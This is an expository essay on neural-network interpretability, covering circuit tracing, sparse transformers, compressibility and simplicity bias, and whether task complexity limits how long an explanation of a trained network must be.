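Nobody knows the full mechanism behind Haiku's answers, so a useful way to check the method is to apply it where researchers have already found much of the mechanism by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this with GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Hanna and colleagues had found in 2023 that particular MLP neurons raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones, with the dividing line depending on the starting year.

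Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 latents and used it to build a graph for the 1711 prompt. The graph revealed many relevant latents without the specialised experiments that Hanna and colleagues had needed. The most influential latent for the answer "18" fired before later years in lists of dates, including one list in Roman numerals. But its effect hardly changed when the researchers varied the starting year. It promoted numbers above 60 in particular, so it could favour 62 even when the starting year was 1790.

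Other latents looked more like entries in a lookup table. One had an effect only for starting years from 1706 to 1714, and another only for 1711. One favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones and fired in ordinary text on the middle word of phrases such as "pros and cons".

A researcher who had only this graph would probably conclude that GPT-2 compares years using a collection of special cases, but the neurons suggest a more general rule. Goodfire notes that it selected the latents with a single prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues combined results from many, and that more prompts might give a cleaner result. With a less familiar behaviour, though, researchers wouldn't know that they needed a cleaner result.

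The design of the dictionary may also contribute. In a toy model with a known mechanism, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that cross-layer transcoders can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps. Suppose one block of a network computes "Texas" from "Dallas" and a later block computes "Austin" from "Texas". A cross-layer latent for "Dallas" can write "Texas" into the first block's output and "Austin" directly into the second's. The sparsity penalty favours this solution because it reproduces both outputs with one active latent instead of two. The resulting graph, however, has no step from Texas to Austin. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that in real language models, ordinary transcoders, which have a separate dictionary for each layer, sometimes lead to very different circuits from cross-layer ones for the same behaviour.

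In Haiku, the graph showed the Texas step, and the California experiment supports it. The direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" are less certain, because a dictionary could create such shortcuts even if the model had none.

Addition is another case where the choice of units affects the explanation. In Haiku's graphs for two-digit sums, some latents estimate the size of the answer, while others work like a lookup table for the last digit, so that numbers ending in 6 and 9 promote answers ending in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models represent numbers partly with repeating waves and add them with a version of the clock method. Ameisen and colleagues think the two accounts mostly describe the same computation at different levels of precision, although some of their latents, such as one for answers beginning with 95, don't fit the wave description.

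### Training networks to have small circuits

All these methods try to untangle a network after training. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead train networks with few connections. They start with an ordinary transformer and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share they keep shrinks during training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few incoming and outgoing connections, which makes it harder to spread one concept over many neurons.

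The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task well when they replaced everything else with average activations. They usually aimed for a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the rest of the network didn't compensate as GPT-2's backup heads had.

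One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects any quotation mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

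Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The average falls as the text gets longer, so two opening brackets give 0.2 in 10 tokens but only 0.05 in 40, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They could also make it close a simple list twice by putting unmatched brackets in a comment beforehand. Dense models of similar ability failed on the long lists too, which suggests that they may use a similar method, though other methods could fail in the same way.

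These predictions are a stricter test than reproducing answers on the original prompts, because they follow from the details of the algorithm. But the researchers chose the three circuits they studied closely because those looked simple, and each took about a day of work. The third, which tracks a variable's type, was only partly clear. More complex tasks still involved neurons with several functions.

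A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. Making a model of a given size sparser shrinks its circuits but makes it worse at predicting code. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers have struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They don't expect to train a frontier model this way.

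The small circuits show that a transformer can do these tasks with simple algorithms when training restricts its connections, but an ordinary dense model has no such restriction and may do them differently. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. In one test, they gave the models text that opened with a double quotation mark and changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark. When they translated this change through the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. A second test, on when to write a colon, had a weaker effect. Changes to the sparse model's signals therefore carried over to the dense model, but this doesn't show that the dense model computes the answer with the same circuit.

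*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights. In a dense model, one weight can contribute to many circuits and do something different in each, so its function is often hard to describe briefly. The study tested one of the sparse coding models, a matched sparse and dense pair trained on simple stories, and the dense model Pythia-70m. Zero weights need no explanation, and the study found explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models, but not in the dense ones.

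## How much structure training produces

The sparse coding models have small circuits because Gao and colleagues forced most of the models' weights to zero. Ordinary training doesn't force weights to zero, so any structure in an ordinary network must come from the data, the network's design or the training procedure. People who say that trained networks have structure may mean different things. A network is compressible if a much shorter description gives the same behaviour. It is organised if it has a part for each job and uses that part wherever the job comes up. It is readable if a person can follow how it works.

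None of these properties guarantees the others. A short program can print a million digits of pi, but nobody could work out the program by looking at the digits. A telephone directory is organised and readable, but you can't shorten it much without losing numbers.

### The argument that networks must be simple

Segerie and Bushnaq (2023), in *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, debated whether researchers could ever turn a large network into a program that people understand. Lucius Bushnaq, who went on to work on the weight decompositions described earlier, thought they could. His argument has four steps:

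1. Networks often have more weights than training examples, yet they do well on new examples.
2. A function that was fitted to data and keeps working on new data must be simple, with a description shorter than the data.
3. The network therefore has a description shorter than its weights.
4. That description looks like an algorithm that someone could write down and run.

Bushnaq contrasts networks with polynomials, which are sums of powers such as 2 + 3x − x³. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, and he expects that a polynomial of that degree fitted to internet text would do terribly on any text it hadn't seen. Suppose, for example, that the correct values at times 1 to 4 are 1, 2, 3 and 4, but somebody records the last one as 5. A cubic has four coefficients, so it can pass through all four recorded points exactly, including the mistake. It then predicts 9 at time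 5 and 16 at time 6, instead of 5 and 6.

Neural networks can also fit data without learning a rule. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues gave each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 a random label, leaving no pattern to find. A standard image network with about 1.6 million weights still learned every label, but it did no better than chance on new images. With the correct labels, the same design got up to 89% of new images right. The network's design and training method therefore don't ensure a simple function on their own, and the data must also contain a pattern.

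The random-label network also shows that a description shorter than the weights is very weak evidence of structure. The network has only memorised its training labels, yet anyone who has the images can in principle recreate it from those labels, the training code and the random seed. A label for one of ten classes takes about 3.3 bits, so the 50,000 labels take about 166,000 bits. The weights take about 53 million bits, so this description is hundreds of times shorter.

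If a network labels 89% of new images correctly, the information needed to label each one falls from 3.3 bits to about 0.85. That is enough to indicate whether the network's answer is right and to correct it if it isn't. The saving applies to any number of new images, so the network must have found a pattern that holds beyond its training set.

Large language models, however, usually don't fit the argument's premise that a network has more weights than training tokens. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, more than its number of weights. Llama 3 8B was trained on more than 15 trillion, nearly 2,000 for each weight. A description could be shorter than this data and still be longer than the weights.

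The mathematics that links simplicity to generalisation also runs mainly in the opposite direction. Suppose a classifier has a description of K bits in a language chosen beforehand, and it learns from n examples. Leaving out a small term for the level of confidence, a standard result is that

error on new examples − error on training examples ≤ √(K·ln 2 / 2n).

With K = 10,000 and n = 1,000,000, the gap is at most about six percentage points. So a short description leads to good generalisation, but the converse doesn't hold. Changing this classifier's answers on a billion inputs that almost never occur would make its description far longer, yet it would do as well as before on new examples.

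By Bushnaq's argument, a network's typical behaviour probably follows some compact pattern, but the network may also contain many special cases for unusual inputs.

### How much smaller a network can get

Researchers have measured compressibility directly by removing weights, or pruning. In 2015, Han and colleagues reduced the image network AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million without losing accuracy. In 2019, Frankle and Carbin found that some small image networks contain subnetworks, often 10 to 20% of the original size, that reach the same accuracy when trained alone from their original starting weights. Large language models can also lose many of their weights, though perhaps a smaller share. In 2023, Frantar and Alistarh removed at least half the weights from models with about 175 billion weights, with little loss of accuracy and no retraining.

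Li and colleagues (2018) measured how many numbers training needs to adjust. Starting from a network's random initial weights, they let training move the weights only along d random directions, with one adjustable number for each direction. They called the smallest d that achieves 90% of the network's normal performance the intrinsic dimension. It was about 750 for a network with 199,210 weights that classifies handwritten digits. Since a short program can regenerate the random directions, about 750 numbers are enough to describe all the weights, a saving of more than 99%. Balancing a simulated pendulum needed only 4 numbers, and playing the video game Pong needed about 6,000.

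The threshold is lenient, though. If the full network classifies 98% of digits correctly, reaching 90% of that accuracy takes only about 88%, so the method can leave out most of what separates a good network from a mediocre one. The 750 numbers are also harder to interpret than the original weights, because each one changes nearly every weight in the network by a random amount.

Aghajanyan and colleagues (2020) later adapted the language model RoBERTa to a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Adjusting 200 numbers gave 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning. This result has a different limitation, because the 200 numbers describe only the adjustment. Nearly all the model's information about language is still in its original weights.

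Other researchers measure the dimension of a network's activations rather than its weights. According to studies cited in *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), the activations of a trained layer lie near curved surfaces that can have orders of magnitude fewer dimensions than the layer has neurons. The dimension of the last hidden layer's activations also strongly predicts accuracy on new data.

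### When a simpler solution wins

According to Bushnaq, networks are compressible because many of their weights are largely redundant. If a network computes w₁·w₂·x, the weights affect the output only through their product. Weights of 1 and 6 give the same function as 2 and 3, so one weight could replace the two.

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a way to count weights like these. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use it to compare solutions that fit the data about equally well. Each solution, together with the similar weights around it, has a score called the free energy:

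free energy ≈ n·L + k·log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss on them, k is the learning coefficient, a measure of complexity, and the logarithm is natural. The solution with the lowest free energy is the most probable given the data. In an ordinary statistical model, k is half the number of parameters, so a model with two parameters would have k = 1. The model w₁·w₂·x also has two parameters, but its solutions with w₁·w₂ = 6 have k = 1/2.

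The learning coefficient depends on how far the weights can move from a solution without raising the loss much. Suppose the best value of a weight w is zero. If the loss rises as w², w has to stay within 0.01 of zero to keep the extra loss below 0.0001. If the loss rises as w⁴, w can be anywhere within 0.1 of zero, a range ten times as wide. The learning coefficient is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴.

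The more accurate of two solutions to the same task might have a loss that is 0.001 lower but a learning coefficient that is 10 higher.

| Training examples (n) | Benefit of lower loss (0.001·n) | Cost of complexity (10·log n) | More probable solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 92 | Simpler |
| 100,000 | 100 | 115 | Simpler |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 138 | More accurate |

The balance changes at about 117,000 examples. The benefit of a lower loss grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the penalty for complexity grows only with its logarithm. With enough data, the formula always favors the more accurate solution, however complicated it is. It therefore allows a network trained on a vast amount of text to be complex, as long as the complexity improves accuracy enough to outweigh the penalty. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also warn that when data are limited, the simpler solution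 may be a shortcut that developers didn't intend.

The formula describes Bayesian inference, which compares all possible settings of the weights at once. Gradient descent follows a single path from a random start and needn't end at the most probable solution. In the addition network, for instance, the formula would favour the circle method over memorisation throughout training, because it fitted the training pairs equally well and was presumably simpler, but the network memorised first.

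Carroll and colleagues (2025) found the reverse order in transformers that learned to continue a series of examples generated by a linear rule. Training first approached a general method, then moved to a solution that relied on memorising and had a higher estimated learning coefficient. The formula predicts this order if more training acts like more data. The finding also means that longer training can make a network more complicated.

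### Simple patterns first

Training tends to find simple functions, which is called simplicity bias. The clearest evidence for it is the order in which networks learn. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan et al., 2026) reviews several studies of this order. Image classifiers first learn how the classes differ on average, then how pairs of measurements vary together, and only later more complex statistics. Early in training, a language model's predictions mostly reflect how common each word is. The model then learns which words tend to follow others, and later uses longer sequences.

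These studies show that networks learn simple patterns first, but not that the finished network is simple. Biderman and colleagues also suggest that networks may just learn frequent patterns first, and that simple patterns happen to be frequent in the data people collect.

It is also unclear what "simple" should mean for a network. In the comments on the Segerie and Bushnaq debate, a reply defending the argument describes the bias as a mixture of a preference for simplicity and a peculiar preference for speed. That would make sense, because a network with a fixed number of layers can't use a short program that takes thousands of steps. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open problem whether training minimises any precise measure of complexity. Researchers have described the bias precisely only in very specific settings. The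 candidate measures include program length, circuit size and the size of the weights, and a network that is simple by one of these could be complicated by another.

### Short descriptions that people can't read

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, Bushnaq's opponent in the debate, said the learning coefficient argument was probably one of the best he had heard that interpretability is feasible. But he saw no reason to expect that people could understand the short description. He said that strong chess players memorise how to play many endgames and that a chess network may do the same, in which case its skill has no short description.

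Bushnaq agrees that networks store facts and memorised positions, but thinks these are the easy part. Researchers could treat them as a database and concentrate on the algorithms that decide when to look something up. Some of these algorithms may be new to people, as the fast Fourier transform once was, but people could learn them. This approach depends on the database being separate from the algorithms, because researchers can't set a stored fact aside if it also affects other computations.

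A commenter on the debate argued that even if a network with a trillion weights had only 100 million effective ones, that would still be far too many for a person to understand. Organisation matters because people understand large systems by studying one part at a time, which is possible only if the parts are fairly independent.

### Similar features in separate networks

If training tends to produce a particular organisation, separately trained networks should resemble one another. Researchers can't compare them neuron by neuron, because the same feature may be in neuron 12 of one network and spread over several neurons of another. They can instead compare which inputs each network represents similarly. If a picture of a wolf has pictures of a husky and a fox as its nearest neighbours in both networks, then the networks represent wolves in a similar way, even if they use different neurons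 to do it.

Simon and colleagues report that, by measures like this, networks with different starting weights, sizes and designs often learn similar representations. Networks trained to recognise objects resemble networks trained to recognise places. Huh and colleagues found in 2024 that the representations in language models become more like those in vision models as the language models improve. Some studies have even matched individual neurons between networks.

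However, Gröger and colleagues showed in 2026 that the apparent convergence depends heavily on the measure of similarity. Some of the similarity may also come from the inputs, since even a random network preserves much of their structure, as the control with sparse autoencoders showed. Two networks can also represent the same animals as similar without using the same steps to recognise them.

Comparisons of circuits also give mixed results. Tigges and colleagues (2024), cited by Biderman and colleagues, found that the general methods circuits use stay much the same across model sizes and stages of training, while the components that carry them out change considerably. In other settings, even the general methods vary between networks that differ only in their random starting weights, and these networks behave differently on unusual inputs.

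### A shared workspace inside Claude

In July 2026, Anthropic reported finding a global workspace in language models, a kind of organisation that would be useful to any system with many different skills. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used a new technique, the Jacobian lens, to find the representations that a model is ready to put into words, which they call the J-space. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) place the J-space in a band of intermediate layers.

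The comparison with neuroscience refers to global workspace theory, which holds that a small part of the brain's activity is available to many processes at once. In Anthropic's example, once a representation of France is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. "Organised" here means that different kinds of question share one representation of France, so the network doesn't need several copies of the same knowledge.

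The patterns in the J-space are smaller than Claude's other representations, but changing them affects how Claude performs on some tasks. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions, such as reasoning silently through intermediate steps.

This result also suggests that much may lie outside the workspace. Fluent speech, correct grammar and the recall of simple facts make up most of what a language model does, and they hardly involve the J-space. The J-space is also likely to be more readable than the rest of the network, because it was found by searching for representations that the model could put into words. Researchers don't yet know how well organised the rest is.

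### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that training can leave a network badly organised. It proposes that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network handles one idea with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if mechanisms that should be independent interfere with one another.

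Researchers compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every position produces the whole picture. A neuron's activations across all positions also form a picture, so researchers can see everything each neuron does.

One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. From 15 pictures at a time, visitors chose the ones they liked as parents for the next generation, and the networks that generated the pictures gradually grew more complex. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into standard layers without changing what it computes. They then used gradient descent to train a second network of the same design, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull. The two networks' pictures look identical.

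The networks are very different inside. The Picbreeder network has only 24 distinct activation patterns. Most are symmetrical, and some correspond to the eyes, the nose or the mouth. In the trained network, the left and right halves don't become symmetrical until the output layer, and the earlier layers contain a patchwork of irregular patterns.

A network can draw a symmetrical picture by computing the distance from the centre line, |x|, and using one function f(|x|) for both sides, or it can use f for the right side and a separate copy of f for the left. The pictures are identical, but in the second case, changing one copy of f alters only one side. Kumar and colleagues found this kind of difference when they varied single weights. In the Picbreeder network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight only distorted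 the picture.

Looking at neurons one at a time can be misleading, as in the earlier example of neurons with activations p + q and p − q. Kumar and colleagues therefore also examined combinations of neurons and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorderly, while the Picbreeder network still produced meaningful variations.

The experiment shows that a network's outputs can be perfect even if its internals are badly organised. But it is weaker evidence about networks that generalise, because the training data included every pixel of the picture. The network never had to handle a new input, so Bushnaq's argument gives no reason to expect a simple solution. People also helped shape the Picbreeder network. They tend to like symmetry, and they chose a symmetrical shape long before anyone saw a skull in it. Kumar and colleagues say that a network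 trained on a great many skulls might learn that skulls are symmetrical, or might become more fractured.

Their evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but it got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. That suggests it used separate methods for counting stationery and animals. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues respond that better outputs could hide the same disorder, as they do with the skull. That is possible, in which case testing outputs can't settle the question and researchers have to examine the models' internal workings.

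The follow-up by Sheppard and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the skull study, suggests that gradient descent can find more orderly solutions if training encourages them. They trained a second network to compress and rebuild the main network's activations, and penalised the main network when its activations were hard to rebuild. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular internal structure. With the same penalty, a transformer that learned division modulo 97 generalised in about a twelfth as many training steps as with weight decay alone, comparing the medians of eight runs. This count excludes training the second network, and both tasks are far smaller in scale than a language model.

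### Readable neurons that the network doesn't need

Some structure is easy to interpret but contributes little to what the trained network does. Image classifiers often contain class-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one category, such as dogs. These neurons looked like ideal starting points for explaining a network because what they detect is obvious.

Biderman and colleagues describe how researchers lost hope that neurons selective for one class, such as dogs, would explain how a network recognises that class. Leavitt and Morcos found that this selectivity can harm a network's performance, and in 2023 Ranadive and colleagues found that the neurons are left over from an early stage of training. A researcher who examined only the finished network could easily have mistaken them for the way it recognises dogs, and the resulting explanation would have been easy to understand but wrong.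 Researchers need an ablation, or a record of how the network developed, to distinguish working parts from leftovers.

### Whether theory can predict the structure

If researchers could calculate which structures training will produce, they would know what to look for in a new network. Two papers from 2026 disagree about how close the field is to doing this.

Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of training is already emerging, and propose calling it learning mechanics. In one of their examples, an image classifier is near the end of training. The activations in its last hidden layer gather tightly around one average for each class, and these averages are equally far apart. With three classes, they form an equilateral triangle. Papyan and colleagues discovered this by experiment in 2020, and later work showed that it follows from the usual loss function and a little weight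 decay.

This prediction about internal structure is the same whether the classes are animals, vehicles or handwritten digits, so it doesn't show how the network tells a cat from a dog. Simon and colleagues accept this kind of limit. They expect the theory to describe broad averages rather than every detail, and to complement interpretability much as physics complements biology. They also say researchers still lack a formal definition of a feature.

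Biderman and colleagues think the field is far from having such a theory. Developers can predict a model's loss quite well from its size and the amount of computation used to train it, but not most of the other properties they care about. For example, without training a large model, nobody can reliably predict which passages of its training text it will memorise. Biderman and colleagues want researchers first to predict properties before training ends, then correct training that is going wrong, and eventually design training that produces the properties they want.

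Researchers have made some progress towards the second of these goals. Chen and colleagues (2024) found that language models suddenly develop an internal representation of sentence structure shortly before their grammar improves. Changing when this representation developed also changed when the grammar improved, which is good evidence that the representation leads to the improvement.

The two papers disagree more about the outlook than about the evidence. The most detailed predictions so far are for very small networks, such as the two-layer adder whose frequencies researchers can trace to its random starting weights. For language models, the finding by Tigges and colleagues suggests that a theory might predict the general method a model will use, but not which of its components will carry it out. Researchers would then know which method to look for in a new model, but would still have to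 locate the components that implement it.

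## Whether the complexity of the task limits the complexity of the explanation

A network can have millions of weights and still do something simple, so it may seem that explaining the network can't be more complicated than the task it performs. The strongest version of this idea is that the explanation never needs to be longer than the shortest program that does the task equally well. Developers trained the network only to do the task, so once someone has described a way of doing it, anything else in the weights would seem to make no difference.

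If the complexity of the task limited the complexity of the explanation, researchers could tell from the task how hard a network would be to explain, and the number of weights wouldn't matter. A network that plays perfect tic-tac-toe would have an explanation of about three rules, however large it was. The addition network casts doubt on this, since its explanation takes pages while the task takes one line of Python. But one example doesn't show where the reasoning fails, or whether part of it is sound.

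### Measuring a task by its shortest program

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define a measure of task complexity to make precise the claim that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge in the first, longest stage of training, and that later training only brings it out. They define a task as the possible inputs and outputs, a probability for each input, and a rule for scoring outputs. A program's performance is its average score over the inputs. The task complexity at performance d, written C(d) here, is the length in bits of the shortest program whose performance is at least d.

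Suppose the task is to decide whether a year y from 1601 to 2000 is a leap year, with every year equally likely. Leap years are divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. Here are three Python programs for the task, at 8 bits per character:

| Program | Length | Years right, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| `0` | 8 bits | 303 (76%) |
| `y%4<1` | 40 bits | 397 (99%) |
| `y%(16,4)[y%25>0]<1` | 144 bits | 400 (100%) |

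The shortest program always outputs "no". The next one leaves out the exception for centuries, so it is wrong only for 1700, 1800 and 1900. The complexity of this task is therefore at most 8 bits at a performance of 75%, at most 40 bits at 99%, and at most 144 bits at 100%. Complexity never falls as the required performance rises, because a program that meets a higher requirement also meets a lower one.

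These figures are upper limits because someone might find a shorter program, and no general procedure can find the shortest one for every task. They also depend on the programming language, but switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, since a program can include an interpreter for the other language. Those extra bits hardly matter for a task that needs a billion bits, but for leap years the interpreter would be far longer than the program itself.

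### What the reader already knows

Python's calendar library contains the leap-year rule, so a program that can call the library needs only `isleap(y)`. Vergara-Browne and colleagues handle such cases by defining a conditional task complexity, the length of the shortest program that reaches d when it can use a given model's weights without counting them toward its length. The same definition works if we replace the weights with what the reader of an explanation knows. The explanation must then include the leap-year rule unless the reader knows it, in which case the words "leap years" are enough to predict the network's answers.

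A program can be far shorter when its length excludes the knowledge it draws on. The researchers tested three open language models on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Before any adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems. A program of 4,358 bits, the size of about 545 characters of text, raised the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. Most of those bits were the Python script that runs the model. The bit count excludes the model's 32 billion weights, which take up about 64 gigabytes.

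It also matters whether the knowledge is easy to use. With a smaller model, SmolLM3, performance kept improving until the programs reached about 6 gigabytes. After the model's later stages of training, lengthening the programs beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. This may be partly because the later training included GSM8K's practice problems. A reader who knows all the relevant concepts but has never applied them to the subject may likewise need a much longer explanation than an expert.

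Knowledge moves the cost somewhere else rather than removing it. Apart from a small constant,

C(d) ≤ C(d, given the knowledge) + length of the knowledge.

If no short program can perform a task, an explanation can be short only for a reader who already has much of the information the task requires.

### A floor for explanations

Some explanations are complete enough that a person could follow them instead of running the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these runnable, meaning someone could turn them into working code. A runnable explanation is a program for the task, so it can't be shorter than the shortest program that does the task equally well.

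The floor is lower for an approximate explanation. Suppose a network answers 95% of inputs correctly and the explanation agrees with the network on 97%. The explanation can be wrong only where the network is wrong or where the two disagree, which is at most 5% + 3% = 8% of inputs, so it scores at least 92%. In general, if every answer is either right or wrong, the network scores d, and the explanation disagrees with it on a fraction e of the inputs, then

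length of the explanation ≥ C(d − e).

A runnable explanation of a network can't be shorter than the shortest program that does the same task, whatever the network's design. If the reader already knows something relevant, the limit is the conditional complexity, which is the length of the shortest program given that knowledge. An explanation that isn't runnable can be shorter. For example, "It looks mainly at the last two digits" may be a true and useful remark about a network that recognises leap years, but nobody could work out the leap years from it.

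### Why there is no matching ceiling

The complexity of a task doesn't limit the complexity of an explanation of a network trained on it. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) measures explanations against a given model instead of a task. The shortest program that reproduces all of a model's outputs exactly is as long as the model's complexity, and any clearly shorter program must differ from the model on at least one input. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it shows that the length of an exact explanation depends on the function the network computes, which may differ from the function computed by the shortest program for the task.

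Suppose a network gets 360 of the 400 years right. The task complexity at 90% is at most 40 bits, because the 40-bit program `y%4<1` is more than 90% accurate. But to predict this network exactly, we need to know which 40 years it gets wrong. There are about 2¹⁸⁴ ways to choose them and fewer than 2¹⁸⁰ programs shorter than 180 bits, so more than nine in ten of the possible sets of outputs need a program of at least 180 bits. That is more than four times the 40 bits, and more than the 144 bits that describe a network with no mistakes. A real network's mistakes may follow a pattern that shortens the description, but the task doesn't guarantee that they do.

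The only general upper limit on the complexity of an explanation is that of the network itself, since running its code with its weights always reproduces what it does. Task complexity does limit the complexity of the simplest network that can do the task. Researchers can compile a short program directly into weights if it needs few enough steps to fit into the layers, and the explanation of such a network is about as long as the program. But people usually want to explain trained networks, which can be far more complicated than the simplest one.

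### When the network uses a longer method

If a network gets all 400 years right, the 144-bit program predicts all its answers for those years. The program may still be a false account of how the network works, since the network might store a separate answer for each year without doing any division.

A longer method doesn't always need a much longer explanation. If a network looks the year up in a table of correct answers, one short sentence explains the method, and anyone who knows the leap-year rule can fill in the table. But if training assigned the years to 400 neurons in no particular order, listing which neuron goes with which year takes about 2,900 bits, twenty times the length of the shortest program.

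Whether to include that list depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to understand the method can leave it out, but someone who wants to change the network's answer for 1900 needs at least the entry for that year. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that how to measure precision is also a choice.

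An explanation of a trained network has to describe the method the network uses, even if a shorter program could do the same task. It can leave out the order of the neurons as an implementation detail, but not the circles and frequencies of the addition network, because without them it would describe a different way of adding. The task also does not limit how roundabout the method can be. A large network could work out leap years in three different ways and take a majority vote. Simplicity bias may keep trained networks away from the most wasteful methods, but nobody has shown that it generally brings them close to the shortest program.

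### Abilities that the task doesn't need

A program's score depends only on the inputs in the task. A network that answers correctly for every year from 1601 to 2000 also gives an answer for each year from 2001 to 2400, and those answers could be anything. In the worst case, describing them takes another 400 bits, while the complexity of the task stays the same.

Language models are an extreme example. Olmo3 32B can solve school maths problems, but it can also translate and follow instructions, and researchers can't infer how it does either from the complexity of the maths task. Its mechanisms for these abilities may overlap, so researchers can't always study how it does maths separately.

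An explanation can be shorter if it covers only certain inputs. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that measures the difference between the explanation and the network only on the inputs that matter for a given purpose. However, such an explanation gives no assurance about unexpected inputs.

Task complexity does limit how long a description of the network's outputs has to be if the task is redefined as "give the same output as this network on every possible input". But that task includes everything the network does, even its quirks and mistakes, so nobody could use it to judge in advance how hard the network would be to explain.

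### Short programs that are hard to read

Few people would recognise the leap-year rule in `y%(16,4)[y%25>0]<1`. The program tests years divisible by 25 for divisibility by 16, and tests all other years for divisibility by 4. This works because a year divisible by both 25 and 16 is divisible by 400. The usual version of the rule is

`y%4==0 and (y%100!=0 or y%400==0)`

which takes 264 bits instead of 144 and is much easier to follow.

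Gauderis and colleagues account for this by splitting the length of an explanation into two components. Representation complexity is the number of bits needed to describe the parts and how they fit together. Interpretation complexity is the number needed to connect those parts to ideas the reader already has. A shorter representation improves the explanation only if it saves more bits than it adds to the interpretation complexity. The compact leap-year program saves 120 bits, or 15 characters, too few to explain the trick with 25 and 16.

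Interpretation complexity varies between readers and is hard to measure, so most methods try to reduce only the complexity of the representation. Gauderis and colleagues note that in practice this often gives readable results too, but doesn't guarantee them.

Program length also leaves out running time. A short program can in principle play perfect Go by working through every possible continuation, so perfect Go counts as a simple task under the definition of task complexity. But there are more than 10 to the power of 10⁴⁸ possible games, so the program would never finish. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the standard measures are a poor model of people because they assume a reader with unlimited computing power. They suggest epiplexity as a possible improvement. This measure, by Finzi and colleagues, allows for an observer with limited computing power.

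### Tasks made of many small rules

Lillicrap and Kording say that nobody can summarise how to judge a Go position immediately, without searching through the games that could follow. They think the rules of good Go play have a heavy tail, meaning that after someone has learned any small number of the most useful rules, the remaining ones together still contain a lot of information about how to play better. People have long tried to condense Go into instruction books, largely without success.

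To see how a heavy tail affects an explanation, suppose a task consists of a million rules, and the k-th most useful rule is worth 1/k. The values 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on add up to about 14.4.

| Rules learned, best first | Share of the total value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 20% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 68% |
| 100,000 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

Every tenfold increase in the number of rules adds 16 percentage points of the total value. About 750 rules give half the value, but 90% takes about 237,000 and 99% about 866,000. At 20 words per rule, the rules for half the value fit in a booklet of 15,000 words, while those for 90% fill nearly fifty books of 100,000 words each, even if every rule is easy to understand.

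The result depends heavily on how fast the value falls from one rule to the next. If each rule is worth half as much as the one before, seven rules give 99% of the total. If the k-th rule is worth 1/k², six rules give 90%. If it is worth 1/√k, even half the value takes about 250,000 rules. Lillicrap and Kording don't measure this for Go, so their argument shows what could make a short explanation impossible, but not how long a good one would be.

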